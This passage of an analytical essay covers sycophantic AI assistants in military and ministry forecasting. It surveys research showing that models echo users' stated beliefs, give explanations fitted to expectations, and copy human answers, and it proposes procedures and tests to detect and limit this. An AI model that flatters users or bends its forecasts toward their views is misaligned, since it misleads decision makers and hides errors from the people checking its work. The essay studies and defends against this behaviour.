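Companies at least learn their sales eventually. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price learned within a month whether they were right, but the factory's results will take years to come in, and by then its sponsor may have a different job.

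### Where governments use language models

Governments already use language models in some of these roles. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveys mostly American systems. The most relevant is REASON, which aims to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions and is run by IARPA, the agency that funded the forecasting tournaments. According to Bokhari, in *LLMs to Fill the Void*, REASON points analysts to information they haven't considered, including evidence against their view, and compares competing explanations.

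Armed forces are also adopting more general AI tools. The US defence department offers staff GenAI.mil, a suite of AI tools that includes Google's Gemini, according to Small Wars Journal. CSET reports that American forces increasingly use chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis and decision support during deployments. The Dutch army is developing its own model, DefGPT, according to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025).

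Vendors promise more than this, including forecasts of political instability and estimates of a plan's chance of success. Probasco and colleagues, who list these advertised tasks, had no exact information about how the systems work. None of these sources describes an official forecast that a language model wrote or changed.

Probasco and colleagues warn that when a language model justifies a recommendation, its reasons tend to match the user's expectations instead of showing how it reached the answer. They cite research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept bad recommendations. They also urge extra scrutiny of AI predictions about human behaviour. Because they wrote in April 2025, before the best systems matched superforecasters, their general doubts about AI forecasts may now be too strong, but that progress doesn't address their concern about explanations. CSET recommends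 that military units train and qualify operators, certify units regularly and keep records of system flaws and user mistakes.

Kwik (2025) argues in *Digital Yes-Men* that sycophancy in military AI does harm in the short term by aggravating officers' existing biases, and in the long term by leading the organisation to trust the system too much. The Asser Institute gives the example of an assistant that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there. Kwik proposes changing the model and training users, including in how to avoid wording that triggers agreement, but thinks developers can never fully remove sycophancy at the design stage.

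The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often any military system behaves this way. Its argument about trust is plausible because an assistant that usually agrees will seem reliable to people who can't yet check its answers. Nobody can check a forecast of the rival's intentions until the deadline, whereas a drone or a patrol might discover the family within the hour.

### The claim about the Iran war

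In early 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The regime survived. *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, an essay by the AI critic Gary Marcus, claims that sycophantic AI contributed to American overconfidence.

Marcus calls the essay a "hot take". It starts from a diplomat's remarks, which he overheard and paraphrased from memory, including that the US had "presumably" used AI in its strategy. He suggests three reasons why AI might have been bad at strategy. Two of them, that AI lacks robust models of the world and can't project into new situations, fit poorly with AI's recent forecasting record. The third is sycophancy, and he finds it easy to imagine some senior defence officials succumbing to it. The essay contains no evidence that anyone asked a language model whether the regime would fall.

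There is better evidence that American forces use AI in operations. Before the war, the army's 18th Airborne Corps had used an AI system called Maven to support artillery fire, according to Probasco and colleagues. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) mentions a Pentagon push to make Maven a permanent programme. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the CIA located Khamenei before the strike and that the air campaign depended on good intelligence, but doesn't say how much of this work involved AI. Even extensive use of AI to find targets wouldn't show that planners used it to decide whether to go to war.

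RUSI and Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* give a rival explanation, in which the intelligence was sound but the president disregarded it. The CIA reportedly warned that hardliners might replace Khamenei, and its director called the idea of regime change "farcical". The secretary of state reportedly dismissed the idea too. Just Security argues that President Trump preferred the Israeli prime minister's more optimistic case. It uses "permission capture" to describe a leader's habit of valuing advice that permits action over advice that complicates it.

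This account has far more evidence than the claim about AI. But it relies heavily on leaks and press reports, and officials who doubted a costly war have an obvious interest in making their doubts known.

In the Michigan Ross article, Axelrod offers another explanation, which involves only human advisers. He says that Trump rewards advisers who agree with him and punishes those who don't, and that this probably contributed to unwarranted optimism about Iran. Senior officials reportedly disagreed bluntly, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. However, RUSI notes that the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after a leaked assessment contradicted the administration's claims about strikes on Iran in 2025, and this may have discouraged other officials from disagreeing.

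These explanations could all be partly true, and existing records might help distinguish between them. Just Security calls on Congress to obtain the agencies' prewar conclusions, including their confidence levels, gaps and dissents, and the assumptions behind the administration's theory of success. These records would show whether the warnings were as clear as the leaks suggest.

To test the claim about AI, investigators would also need the planners' prompts, the model's full answers, the model version and the time of each exchange. They could then rerun the prompts with neutral wording to see whether the planners' stated beliefs had shifted the answers. They would need successive drafts of the planning papers to see whether any of those answers reached the decision makers, and whether they arrived before the president had made up his mind.

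## Getting an independent estimate from the assistant

The most direct safeguard is to collect the assistant's forecast and the planning chief's separately and compare them afterwards, because the assistant can't echo a belief it hasn't been given. Experiments support parts of this approach, especially keeping the two judgments apart, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on official forecasts.

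### Six steps for one forecast

1. Write a question that events can settle. "Will UN monitors report on 1 July that no rival troops remain within 20 kilometres of the border?" names the event, the deadline and the source. This stops people from reinterpreting the forecast later, and it removes premises like the one in "assess why the rival will back down".
2. Have each person privately record a probability and a one-line reason before consulting an assistant or a colleague. This prevents the chief's view, or the AI's, from spreading to everyone else.
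3. Put the question to the assistant with a neutral prompt in a fresh session, ideally through someone who doesn't know the chief's forecast. This guards against an echo. Asking several times and taking the median also removes some of the random variation between answers.
4. Reveal all the forecasts at once, so that nobody can adjust a number to match the AI's or quietly discard an unwelcome answer.
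5. Discuss the difference. If the chief said 70% and the assistant 45%, one of them may have had information that the other lacked, such as a diplomatic cable or the historical rate of withdrawals. This makes it harder to dismiss the inconvenient number without a reason.
6. Record any revision and the reason for it. If the chief moves to 60% because of the historical rate, the ministry can later check whether revisions like hers help. Without a reason on file, nobody can distinguish a response to evidence from a response to pressure.

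Withholding the chief's forecast until the assistant has given its own estimate works better than sharing the forecast and telling the assistant to ignore it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, an AI instructed to work independently still matched the clinicians' diagnoses far more often when the clinicians had given theirs first.

The wording of a question can favour one answer even when it reveals no preference. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices such as what to name a cat. On average, they answered yes 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% of the time when the question also named the alternative, and 71% of the time to "Should I go with Luna?" Forecasts may depend less on wording than one-word answers about taste do, but the ministry can easily check. In separate sessions, it can ask for the probability that the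 troops will be gone and the probability that some will remain, which should add up to 100%. If the answers are 50% and 60%, the second implies a 40% chance that the troops will be gone, and averaging that with the first gives 45%.

### How the chief's view can leak in

Some assistants have a memory feature that carries notes from earlier conversations into new chats, so the model could receive a view the chief expressed last week along with today's neutral question. The ministry should switch memory off or use a separate account for forecasts. Continuing an old chat is riskier, because the whole earlier argument remains in the prompt. Guo and colleagues cite several studies in which models accepted users' mistaken suggestions and compounded the errors in later turns.

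An attached draft shows the assistant both the user's conclusion and the arguments for it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability exercises along with a wrong but plausible solution that a model had produced. Every model configuration lost accuracy, and some of the best performers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable to the wrong solutions. A well-argued memo about why the rival will withdraw could mislead an assistant in a similar way.

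Attaching the cables and data behind the memo is safer. But if the staff choose only cables that point to a withdrawal, the assistant will get one-sided evidence even if the question is neutral. They could instead attach every cable on the subject from a fixed period, or let someone who doesn't know the chief's view choose which ones to include.

System instructions are standing text that a vendor or employer adds to every conversation. They are easy to overlook because users usually don't see them. A ministry's instructions might state its official position or tell the assistant to work from current planning assumptions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, one extra instruction made the assistant's arguments more one-sided. Whoever runs the forecasts should read these instructions and remove anything that favours an outcome. If the assistant can search internal files, the ministry should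 also exclude its own assessments from the search. Otherwise, the assistant may find the chief's memo even if nobody attaches it.

### When the person and the AI disagree

The procedure is weakest at the revision step, because people often keep their first answer when they should change it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested an alternative called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person judges the case independently, and that answer is final.

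Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which an AI gives advice and one person decides. They used 10 existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They worked out what the tree would have decided by pairing up people's recorded answers, without running it with live participants. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

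The main reason was that people with an adviser changed their minds too rarely. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. The second person in the tree, who had no earlier answer to defend, chose the AI's correct answer 71% of the time.

This advantage reverses when the AI is wrong. If their own answer was correct, people with an AI adviser kept it 80% of the time, while the second person in the tree chose the first person's correct answer only 47% of the time, perhaps because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. Across all the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than AI advice. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

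#### The accuracy formula

Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all the judgments are independent. The tree's accuracy is

pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI.

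If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, this comes to 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, or 82.6%. The first person and the AI disagree in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases, so the tree needs an average of 1.38 people per case. The table compares the tree with other arrangements. The figure for AI advice assumes that people adopt correct opposing advice 34% of the time and reject wrong opposing advice 80% of the time, as they did in the datasets.

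| Arrangement | Accuracy | People per case |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70.0% | 1 |
| One person with AI advice | 75.4% | 1 |
| Majority vote, with a third person only if two disagree | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| AI alone | 80.0% | 0 |
| Tree with independent judgments | 82.6% | 1.38 |
| Tree in which the AI copies the first person half the time | 76.3% | 1.19 |
| Tree in which the AI always copies the first person | 70.0% | 1 |

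The last two rows show how sycophancy affects the tree. If the AI sees the first person's answer and always copies it, the two never disagree, so nobody calls the second person. Accuracy falls to 70%, the same as for one person working alone. A manager looking only at the records would see perfect agreement and lower staff costs, and might think the system was working well. An unexpectedly low rate of disagreement is a reason to check whether the AI has seen people's answers, although people and AI can also agree because they share the same information.

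The 82.6% is optimistic even without copying, because it assumes that mistakes are independent. If the second person instead picks the right answer at the rates found in the datasets (71% when the AI is right and 47% when it is wrong), the tree's accuracy in this example drops to 79.6%. That is slightly below the AI alone but about four points above AI advice.

AI advice could match the tree if people were better at telling good advice from bad. To reach 82.6% accuracy in this example while rejecting 80% of wrong advice, they would have to adopt 64% of correct opposing advice, nearly twice the rate that Berger and colleagues found. Explaining the AI's answers didn't reliably bring people up to the tree's accuracy. The tree was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three.

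#### Who should break the tie

The tree's main drawback is the time a second person spends reviewing each case where the AI and the first person disagree. They disagreed in 20% to 49% of cases across the datasets. The second person should be a good forecaster, because the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice when that person came from the least accurate third of participants.

The three cases in which explained advice did better all came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and, unaided, were right only 51% of the time. This is worrying for a ministry because, if its analysts are no better than the experts whose predictions Tetlock collected, asking a second analyst adds little more than tossing a coin.

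### The tree on geopolitical questions

*The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), includes two sets of yes-or-no forecasts of world events. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 111 people recruited online and a statistical model forecast 52 events. In the ForecastBench data, 500 members of the public and Claude 3.5 Sonnet forecast 422 events. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people in the first set, where it also needed 28% fewer human judgments, and 4.5 points more accurate in the second.

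The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in both datasets and in the paper's other four. So these results support the tree as a way to keep people involved with a modest loss of accuracy, which is how Berger and colleagues present it. They argue that someone should be accountable for each decision. A ministry also has its own reason to involve people, since its analysts may have secret information, whereas the people in these datasets were members of the public. But today's AI is far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the ministry shouldn't assume that adding its analysts will improve the AI's forecasts.

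The tree also ignores the difference between a forecast of 51% and one of 95%, because both count as "yes". A ministry that needs probabilities could call a second analyst whenever the first analyst and the AI differ by more than, say, 15 points, and use the median of the three forecasts. If the first analyst's forecast is 70%, the AI's is 45% and the second analyst's is 50%, the median is 50%. Berger and colleagues did not test this version.

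### Questions, attributions and requests for criticism

Most people who consult an assistant won't follow six steps, so it would be useful if better wording alone could stop the assistant from echoing their beliefs. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions that varied in confidence and in who held the view. Two AI judges scored the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for agreement, flattery and similar behaviour.

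Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, and their scores rose with the user's expressed certainty. Of several methods tested for reducing sycophancy in answers to assertions, the most effective was to have one model rewrite the assertion as a question and pass only the question to a second model. Having a single model rewrite the assertion before answering it was less effective, but better than telling it to respond "without being sycophantic".

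The two-model version probably worked best because the second model never saw the user's opinion. Following a stated opinion with a question doesn't offer the same protection. When users in Parikh's study wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement averaged 24 points higher than for the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Sounding unsure didn't help either, since models agreed more with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?"

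Attributing the view to someone else is a weaker remedy. Dubois and colleagues had models change "I believe" to "the user believes" before answering, which reduced sycophancy slightly, but by less than simply telling them not to be sycophantic. The chief's opinion is still in the prompt, and it may have more influence if she attributes it to a more authoritative source, for example by writing "a senior analyst believes the rival will withdraw". Shapira and colleagues found that models followed experts more often than they followed the user.

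*TRUTH DECAY* (2025) includes an instruction to "be skeptical of information that comes directly from the user". Instructions like this could also make the assistant discount a genuine cable the user provides.

Dubois and colleagues measured sycophancy rather than accuracy, and their questions, on subjects such as hobbies and health, had no correct answers. The best evidence on whether prompts improve forecasts comes from *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave four models 100 questions from ForecastBench, using a plain request for a probability and 37 variations on it. The table shows how some of the variations changed the Brier score; negative numbers are improvements.

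| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think of how often similar events happen out of 100 cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical rate | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Imagine that the forecast failed and explain why (a premortem) | −0.008 |
| Critique your own answer | −0.004 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

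Only the two harmful effects were statistically significant in the main analysis. In a simpler analysis, the two prompts about historical rates also produced significant improvements. A second study combined the more promising prompts and added others from published research and from the AI companies' own prompt-writing tools. None clearly improved accuracy, and one written by a superforecaster made it worse by 0.023.

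It is surprising that prompting for Bayesian reasoning made forecasts worse, since Bayes' rule is the correct way to update a forecast. One possible reason is overconfidence. Forecasts were an average of 20 percentage points away from 50% with the Bayesian prompt, compared with 13 with the plain request. Newer models may handle the prompt better. The four in the main study were from 2024, and their average Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.23 were only slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

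Requests for criticism therefore did little to improve forecasts that began with a neutral prompt. They might do more when the prompt contains a user's opinion, a case Schoenegger and colleagues didn't test. They can also produce points to discuss in step 5, even if the forecast doesn't change. For the forecast, the ministry should leave out the chief's opinion, ask about historical rates and not spend much time on clever wording.

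### Testing before purchase and after updates

A ministry choosing an assistant can run a belief-shift test on each candidate. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to probability forecasts from nine recent models. They asked each question with and without the user's view or financial interest, and expressed the shift as a percentage of the largest shift possible in that direction. For example, a neutral forecast of 45% can rise by at most 55 points. If the assistant gives 56% to a user who expects the event, its forecast has moved 11 of those 55 points, and it scores 20.

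Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest scores, at 9. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 16, Kimi K3 scored 20, and the most easily swayed model scored 35. If the neutral estimate is 45%, a score of 9 means a rise to about 50% and a score of 35 means a rise to 64%, so the choice of assistant could matter a lot.

Published scores are useful for a shortlist, but they don't cover the ministry's own system instructions, memory settings and document search. The ministry could test these by writing two versions of 50 of its own questions, one stating a belief of 20% and the other 80%, and asking each version five times in fresh sessions, for a total of 500 answers. It should add some requests for memos, because models lean further toward the user's view when asked to do a task, and some prompts that contain real evidence, to check that the assistant still responds to it. *SyPS* (2026) offers other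 wordings to adapt, including users who say they are completely sure and users who plead for reassurance.

In Parikh's results, the measured effect of adding "right?" ranged from −1 to −17 points depending on which neutral question was the baseline, so it is safer to compare the 20% and 80% versions with each other than with a neutral one. When Parikh repeated the test on 91 models, their ranking barely changed, but 22 of them moved into or out of statistical significance. A ministry should therefore use the test to compare assistants and be wary of setting a strict pass mark.

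It should also change the wording regularly and keep it private. GPT-5.6 Luna was 28 points less likely to agree than at baseline when the user added "right?", but 48 points more likely when the user claimed to have settled on the choice. A test that used only "right?" would have missed the increase.

The ministry should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model or ministry staff change the system instructions. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows how quickly a familiar assistant can become more sycophantic. A contract could require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available until the ministry has tested the new one.

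Parikh's test, which asks for one-word answers, costs about a dollar per model. Forecasts that involve searching and long reasoning cost more. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for one specialised forecast. At that price, 500 answers would cost $4,000, which is still little for a ministry that may move troops based on the results.

### Keeping records and scoring three forecasts

For each forecast, the ministry should save the prompt, the full answer, the attachments, the system instructions, the model version and the date. A reviewer can then see whether the request was neutral and rerun it if it wasn't. The records also show which analysts had seen the assistant's answer, which a statistician needs to know before pooling their forecasts. The records will be incomplete if staff consult other assistants on their phones, which is more likely if managers use the records to embarrass people.

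Once a question resolves, the ministry should score the chief's first forecast, the assistant's forecast and the revised forecast separately. Suppose that after several years their Brier scores are 0.21, 0.17 and 0.19. The revisions helped the chief, but she would have done better to adopt the assistant's number. If the revised forecasts had scored 0.23, the discussions would have made her forecasts worse. A ministry that kept only the final forecasts could not tell whether the discussions had helped or hurt.

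It should also score the simple average of the first two forecasts, which takes no extra work. The average's Brier score can never be worse than the midpoint between the two forecasters' scores, which is 0.19 here. If the revised forecasts only reach 0.19, the discussions have improved accuracy no more than averaging would have.

Small differences take many questions to detect. When Schoenegger and colleagues compared two prompts on the same question, the difference in Brier score typically had a standard deviation of around 0.12. With that much variation, the ministry would need (2 × 0.12/0.02)² = 144 resolved questions before a true difference of 0.02 was twice its standard error. It would probably need more to compare a person with an AI, since their forecasts are likely to differ more than those of one model under two prompts.

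#### Questions that take years to resolve

A ministry that forecasts ten major events a year would wait more than a decade for 144 results. It can learn faster by adding smaller questions that bear on its major forecasts. When forecasting whether the rival will still claim the territory in 2032, it might also forecast whether the rival will renew its border commander's appointment this spring or attend talks in the autumn. Accuracy on these questions may not carry over to the long-range forecast, but the results are better than no feedback.

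Another option is to score an early forecast against a later one, assuming the later one is closer to the truth. This is risky with a sycophantic assistant, because if the chief's opinion has influenced the later forecast, her early forecast will look accurate only because the assistant repeated it. The belief-shift test avoids this problem because it measures only how far answers move, and the ministry can run it today on questions that won't resolve until 2032.

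### What withholding the chief's view loses

The full procedure takes time and isn't worth using for every forecast. In an emergency, the chief can write down her own number and then ask a neutral question in a new chat. This takes a few minutes and preserves the most important separation, the one between her estimate and the assistant's. The ministry can reserve second analysts and formal discussions for forecasts that could change a costly decision.

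A more serious objection is that the chief's opinion may itself be evidence. If her record gives her view a likelihood ratio of 2, an assistant that isn't given it will be less accurate than one that gives it the right weight. But the ministry can apply that weight itself after step 4, using her record, which the assistant doesn't have.

It should also give the assistant the evidence behind her view, without the conclusion. For example, it could include "A cable of 3 March reports that fuel convoys turned back" but leave out "we assess that the rival is preparing to leave", which reveals what the ministry believes. If secrecy rules keep the cable out of a commercial system, everyone should treat the assistant's number as a forecast based on public information.

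If the rules allow it, the ministry can ask the assistant twice in separate sessions, first without the cables and then with them. If the forecast rises from 45% to 58%, the cables account for 13 of the 25 points between the assistant's first forecast and the chief's. The remaining 12 may reflect experience she can't easily put into words, or overconfidence. The ministry shouldn't then double the odds in the second forecast because of her record, since her opinion already reflects the same cables and the ministry would be counting them twice.

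## Devil's advocates, human and AI

Collecting the planning chief's forecast and the assistant's separately shows where they differ. If the two forecasts agree, or if the whole committee expects the rival to withdraw, the ministry may still want someone to argue the other side. Experiments suggest that appointing a critic gets groups to examine their assumptions more carefully, but there is much less evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate. Colleagues who really disagree seem to help more. An AI instructed to object is cheaper than a human critic but has most of the same weaknesses.

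### Appointed critics and real ones

A devil's advocate is a person or system assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they agree with it. Pope Sixtus V created the original post in the late 16th century to collect every possible argument against candidates for sainthood, according to the CIA's *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, a history by James Marchio.

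A red team plays the adversary, but it doesn't have to disagree with the chief. Its members would try to think like the rival's generals, and they might conclude, as the chief does, that the generals will withdraw. People use the term loosely, though, and an American law of 2004 applies "red team analysis" to alternative analysis in general.

The chief's colleague who puts the chance of a withdrawal at 50% is doing neither job, because he objects on the basis of something he knows or believes. His objection is evidence about the rival, unlike that of a devil's advocate, who would have objected anyway.

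### Israel's permanent critic

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel when they attacked on 6 October 1973. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes the assumption behind the failure. Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to support an invasion, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Aman had ample evidence of the coming attack but interpreted it to fit this "concept". After an official inquiry, Aman set up a review department to argue against its own assessments. Israelis call the department Ipcha Mistabra, roughly "the opposite view".

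*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes the powers of the devil's advocate department in Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate. Kuperwasser ran Aman's research division until 2006, so the department had criticised his own analysts. Its experienced officers wrote papers against the analysts' conclusions and sent them directly to the head of Aman and all major decision makers. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considered unlikely. Kuperwasser lists no power to change the official estimate or to make anyone answer the department's criticism.

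Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo against their own department, but few did. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessments already included a range of opinions, and says that senior officers didn't criticise analysts who wrote such memos. Analysts may still have worried about their careers.

*Intelligence Supervision*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, reviews a 2023 history of the department written with access to Aman's internal documents. According to the history, analysts often wrote so vaguely, or mixed so many arguments together, that critics had no clear claim to attack. Forecasts that vague also cannot be scored. The department's confrontational style strained its relations with the analysts, and the department was most effective when the head of Aman trusted its leader.

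The history judges the department by whether it encourages competition between interpretations, rather than by whether its own assessments are right. This is a reasonable aim for a critic, but a department could achieve it without making anyone's forecasts more accurate.

#### The warnings of September 2023

By 2023, the department consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that its commander's rank had been lowered. In an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, a former deputy foreign minister writes that the department reported to the head of Aman, whose assessments it was supposed to criticise, and that its staff relied mainly on summaries analysts had already written, which could leave out the same evidence the analysts had missed.

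The head of the department still challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he did so four times between 21 and 27 September, shortly before Hamas attacked on 7 October. He gave two of the warnings in notes that went to decision makers throughout the army and government, and two in meetings. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations.

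He was right about the most important question his department faced, but one case isn't enough to judge the department's accuracy. The account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, and the passages quoted from it give no probability or date. There also seems to be no public count of the department's earlier warnings, including those that came to nothing.

His job may have made the warning easier to dismiss. Suppose an official assessment has an 80% chance of being right. If the department objects to every assessment, its objection should leave that figure at 80%. If it objects to 40% of wrong assessments and only 10% of right ones, its objection should lower the figure to 50%. A minister who doesn't know how selectively the department objects could easily mistake a serious warning for a routine objection.

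But that can't be the whole explanation, because Israeli commanders also ignored junior analysts and border sentries who had no devil's advocate role and were reporting what they saw. Hanauer and Connell doubt that the department could have persuaded leaders so attached to their assumption, however many staff it had. The first request they found from a senior leader for a sceptical review of the intelligence on Gaza came on the morning of the attack.

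### American alternative analysis

American intelligence also failed to foresee the 1973 war, and William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus. His staff tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts and then interviewed senior intelligence managers, most of whom opposed making the role permanent.

According to the CIA history, some critics thought an advocate would drift toward extreme positions because everyone knew he was playing a role. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an objection the agencies had no reason to believe. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, pointed out that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are. In February 1975, Colby's staff suggested, as a compromise, appointing an advocate only for papers that were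 controversial or unusually important, or in which a mistake would be very damaging. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

In 1976, three outside groups, each called Team B, challenged US intelligence analysts on Soviet forces. The groups on missile accuracy and air defence worked constructively. The third, on Soviet objectives, wrote a long polemic that soon leaked, and many intelligence officers remember the whole exercise as politicised. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA set up a Red Cell to write papers that would provoke thought rather than give an authoritative assessment. The Red Cell didn't prevent the intelligence failure on Iraq a year later, when no one used devil's advocacy on the weapons estimate.

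The most relevant evaluation comes from the research organisation RAND. Hanauer and Connell quote its finding that intelligence reports using structured techniques, which include devil's advocacy, covered a broader range of outcomes than other reports. That could help a ministry prepare for an attack it hadn't imagined. But the finding doesn't show that the techniques improved accuracy, because a report can cover more outcomes without giving a better probability for any of them.

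### Experiments with assigned critics

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan tested three ways for a group to make a strategic decision. In devil's advocacy, some members criticise a proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, some members build a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. The remaining groups had no assigned critic and discussed the case until they reached consensus.

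Both kinds of structured conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision. Those benefits could reasonably matter to a chief who needs her committee's cooperation.

Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the opposite ranking when 25 groups worked on a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, although it took longer. It is therefore unclear which method is better. Both experiments measured the quality of a group's plans and assumptions, not the accuracy of its predictions.

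Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis statistically combined the results of many experiments. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk similarly conclude from past research that both methods improve on expert advice that nobody opposes. Unopposed advice is a low standard for comparison, and it resembles the chief's situation if she reads her assistant's page alone, but not if she takes it to a committee that asks hard questions.

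The results are less clear for the tasks most like forecasting, in which people learn to predict a quantity from several imperfect indicators and researchers can check the predictions against a right answer. Schweiger and Finger (1984) described earlier findings from these and other tasks as equivocal. Their own results suggested that the order in which people saw the material could matter, which raised doubts about how researchers had been testing the two methods.

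#### A critic who means it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared assigned critics with real dissenters in experiments published in 2001. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of them. Each participant considered a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three favoured low compensation, as the participant did. In some groups the third argued for high compensation, using the same arguments whether she presented them as her own opinion or said the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

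Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view instead of new possibilities. If the chief reacted the same way, she might answer the critic's points and leave the meeting at 80% instead of 70%.

A follow-up experiment compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to agree with it. The real dissenter was more effective than all three, as measured by the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. Nemeth said in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. But the third advocate believed what she was arguing, so being assigned to make an objection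 seems to weaken it.

These experiments measured thinking rather than accuracy, but there is some evidence that real disagreement also helps groups find the right answer. De Dreu and Weingart cite work by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion. In related experiments, each member of a hiring panel knows different facts, and the best candidate stands out only when the members combine what they know. Panels that start out agreeing on the wrong candidate hardly ever find the best one, but panels that start out divided do so more often, even if no one favoured that person at first.

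A dissenter can help even when wrong, because settling the argument forces people to share what they know. This should be useful to a ministry whose analysts have read different cables, but it will be less useful if only a rival knows the decisive fact.

A committee may also treat formal dissent as proof that it has been rigorous. Kuperwasser wrote in 2007 that Israel's devil's advocate office prevented groupthink in Aman's assessments. In 2023 the assessment was wrong even though the office still existed and its head had made his case at two meetings.

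Before appointing a devil's advocate, the chief should find out whether anyone already disagrees with her. If her analysts have recorded their forecasts privately, she can ask whoever gave a withdrawal the lowest probability to speak first. If everyone agrees, assigning a critic makes more sense.

### AI as the critic

An AI critic costs little to run and has no career to protect. In an early experiment, Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin (2024) added a critic based on a language model to groups already making decisions with the help of an AI recommendation. Some versions of the critic argued against the recommendation, and others against the group's majority. The versions that opposed the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups follow good AI advice and reject bad advice, usually without adding much to people's workload. In the chief's case, the choice of target would hardly matter, because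 the recommendation echoes her own opinion.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups of three senior members and one junior. One junior member said the AI made disagreeing less lonely. But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member said that if the outcome would be the same either way, it was better to save the energy and decide without AI. The paper hypothesizes, but does not show, that moderate challenge may improve decisions while too much overloads the group.

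An AI can also pass on a real person's objection. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposed a system that does this, and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two versions against ordinary group chat. In one, GPT-4o wrote its own rebuttals to the majority's opinion. In the other, the minority member could also privately send it arguments, which it included in its messages without revealing their source.

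The second version seems more promising for a ministry because a person who may know something chose to object. It could let junior analysts challenge the chief without risking their careers. However, anonymity hides that a colleague believes the objection, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that dissent is effective in large part because the dissenter believes it. If the others assume the AI invented the argument, they may discount it. A ministry could avoid this by labelling such messages as coming from an unnamed colleague.

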